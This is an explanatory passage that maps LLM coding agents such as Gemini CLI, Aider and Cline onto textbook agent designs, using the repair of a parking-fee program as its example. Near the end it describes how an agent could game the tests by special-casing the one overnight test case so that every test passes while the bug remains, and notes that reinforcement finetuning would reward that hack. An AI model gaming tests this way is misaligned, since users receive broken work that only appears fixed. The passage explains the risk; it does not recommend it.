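A language model stores nothing between calls, so by itself it is like a simple reflex agent whose latest percept is a very long text. The surrounding program builds that text by adding each action and its result to a growing record. A table-driven agent also adds to a record before looking up its action, but here a neural network replaces the impossibly large table. The agent has internal state only if "agent" means the model together with its context.

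The record can grow only until it fills the model's context window. Mini-swe-agent, a minimal agent in Rombaut's study, sends the model its entire history and crashes when the history no longer fits. Gemini CLI has the model summarise a long history and then check the summary for important omissions. The summary is much closer to the textbook's internal state than a full record is, but it may leave out an instruction such as "never edit the tests". Later calls to the model would then lack that instruction unless it appears elsewhere in the prompt.

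**Files.** The agent does not have to remember its repair, because it can open the file to check. In Bundy's terms, the file externalises state. But the user may edit the same file while the agent is working, which makes the copy in the agent's context out of date. Cline, another agent in the study, watches for these changes. An agent that doesn't has to reread the file or risk acting on an old version.

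The instruction "Fix the overnight charges" is a goal because it describes a situation to bring about. "Never edit the tests" works like a rule, and "keep the change small" is a preference, though it comes with no numbers for how much extra code a more thorough repair would justify. The textbook's designs would put these in different parts of a program, but this agent has all three in one text, and the model processes them in the same way. This is the main reason the agent fits several designs at once.

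This also makes a rule in the prompt weaker than a rule in a program. The model will probably follow the instruction about tests, but nothing forces it to. Gemini CLI has a separate policy engine that can block a tool call or require the user's approval, whatever the model has written. A user who needs certainty should put the rule there.

The agent's goal is easy to change. If the user next asks for a discount on Sundays, the agent starts working on it without anyone writing new rules or retraining the model, whereas a taxi with rules for only one destination would need new rules to go anywhere else. But a goal-conditioned policy could also switch goals this way, so this doesn't show that the agent predicts the results of its edits before making them.

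A failed test gives the agent a percept, such as the message "expected 8, got −16". A test can also serve as the agent's goal test, but in Gemini CLI the loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit, so the weight given to the tests depends on the model. In Aider, the surrounding program can run the tests and return any errors to the model for another attempt, up to a set number of times, which makes the tests part of the control program.

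In either case, the agent can pass the tests without satisfying the user. If the only overnight test is the stay from 22:00 to 6:00, the agent could add a special case that returns 8 for exactly those hours. Every test would pass, but a driver who parked from 23:00 to 7:00 would still be charged for −16 hours.

Gemini CLI can save notes in a file that it loads in later sessions. If it mishandles a parking time that runs past midnight and records that such times can occur, it may avoid the same mistake next month, with no change to the language model. Rombaut counts such notes as persistent memory only if the agent writes them. A sentence in the file is therefore learned if the agent added it, but built-in knowledge if the user added the same sentence.

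A developer could also retrain the language model on thousands of repairs, using the tests to supply the reward. This is reinforcement finetuning, the last of van Duijn and colleagues' five styles, and it would reward the special case for 22:00 as much as the proper repair. The learning element would then run in the developer's data centre rather than on the user's computer. The copy that repaired the parking program would not learn from the repair, but the next version of the model might.
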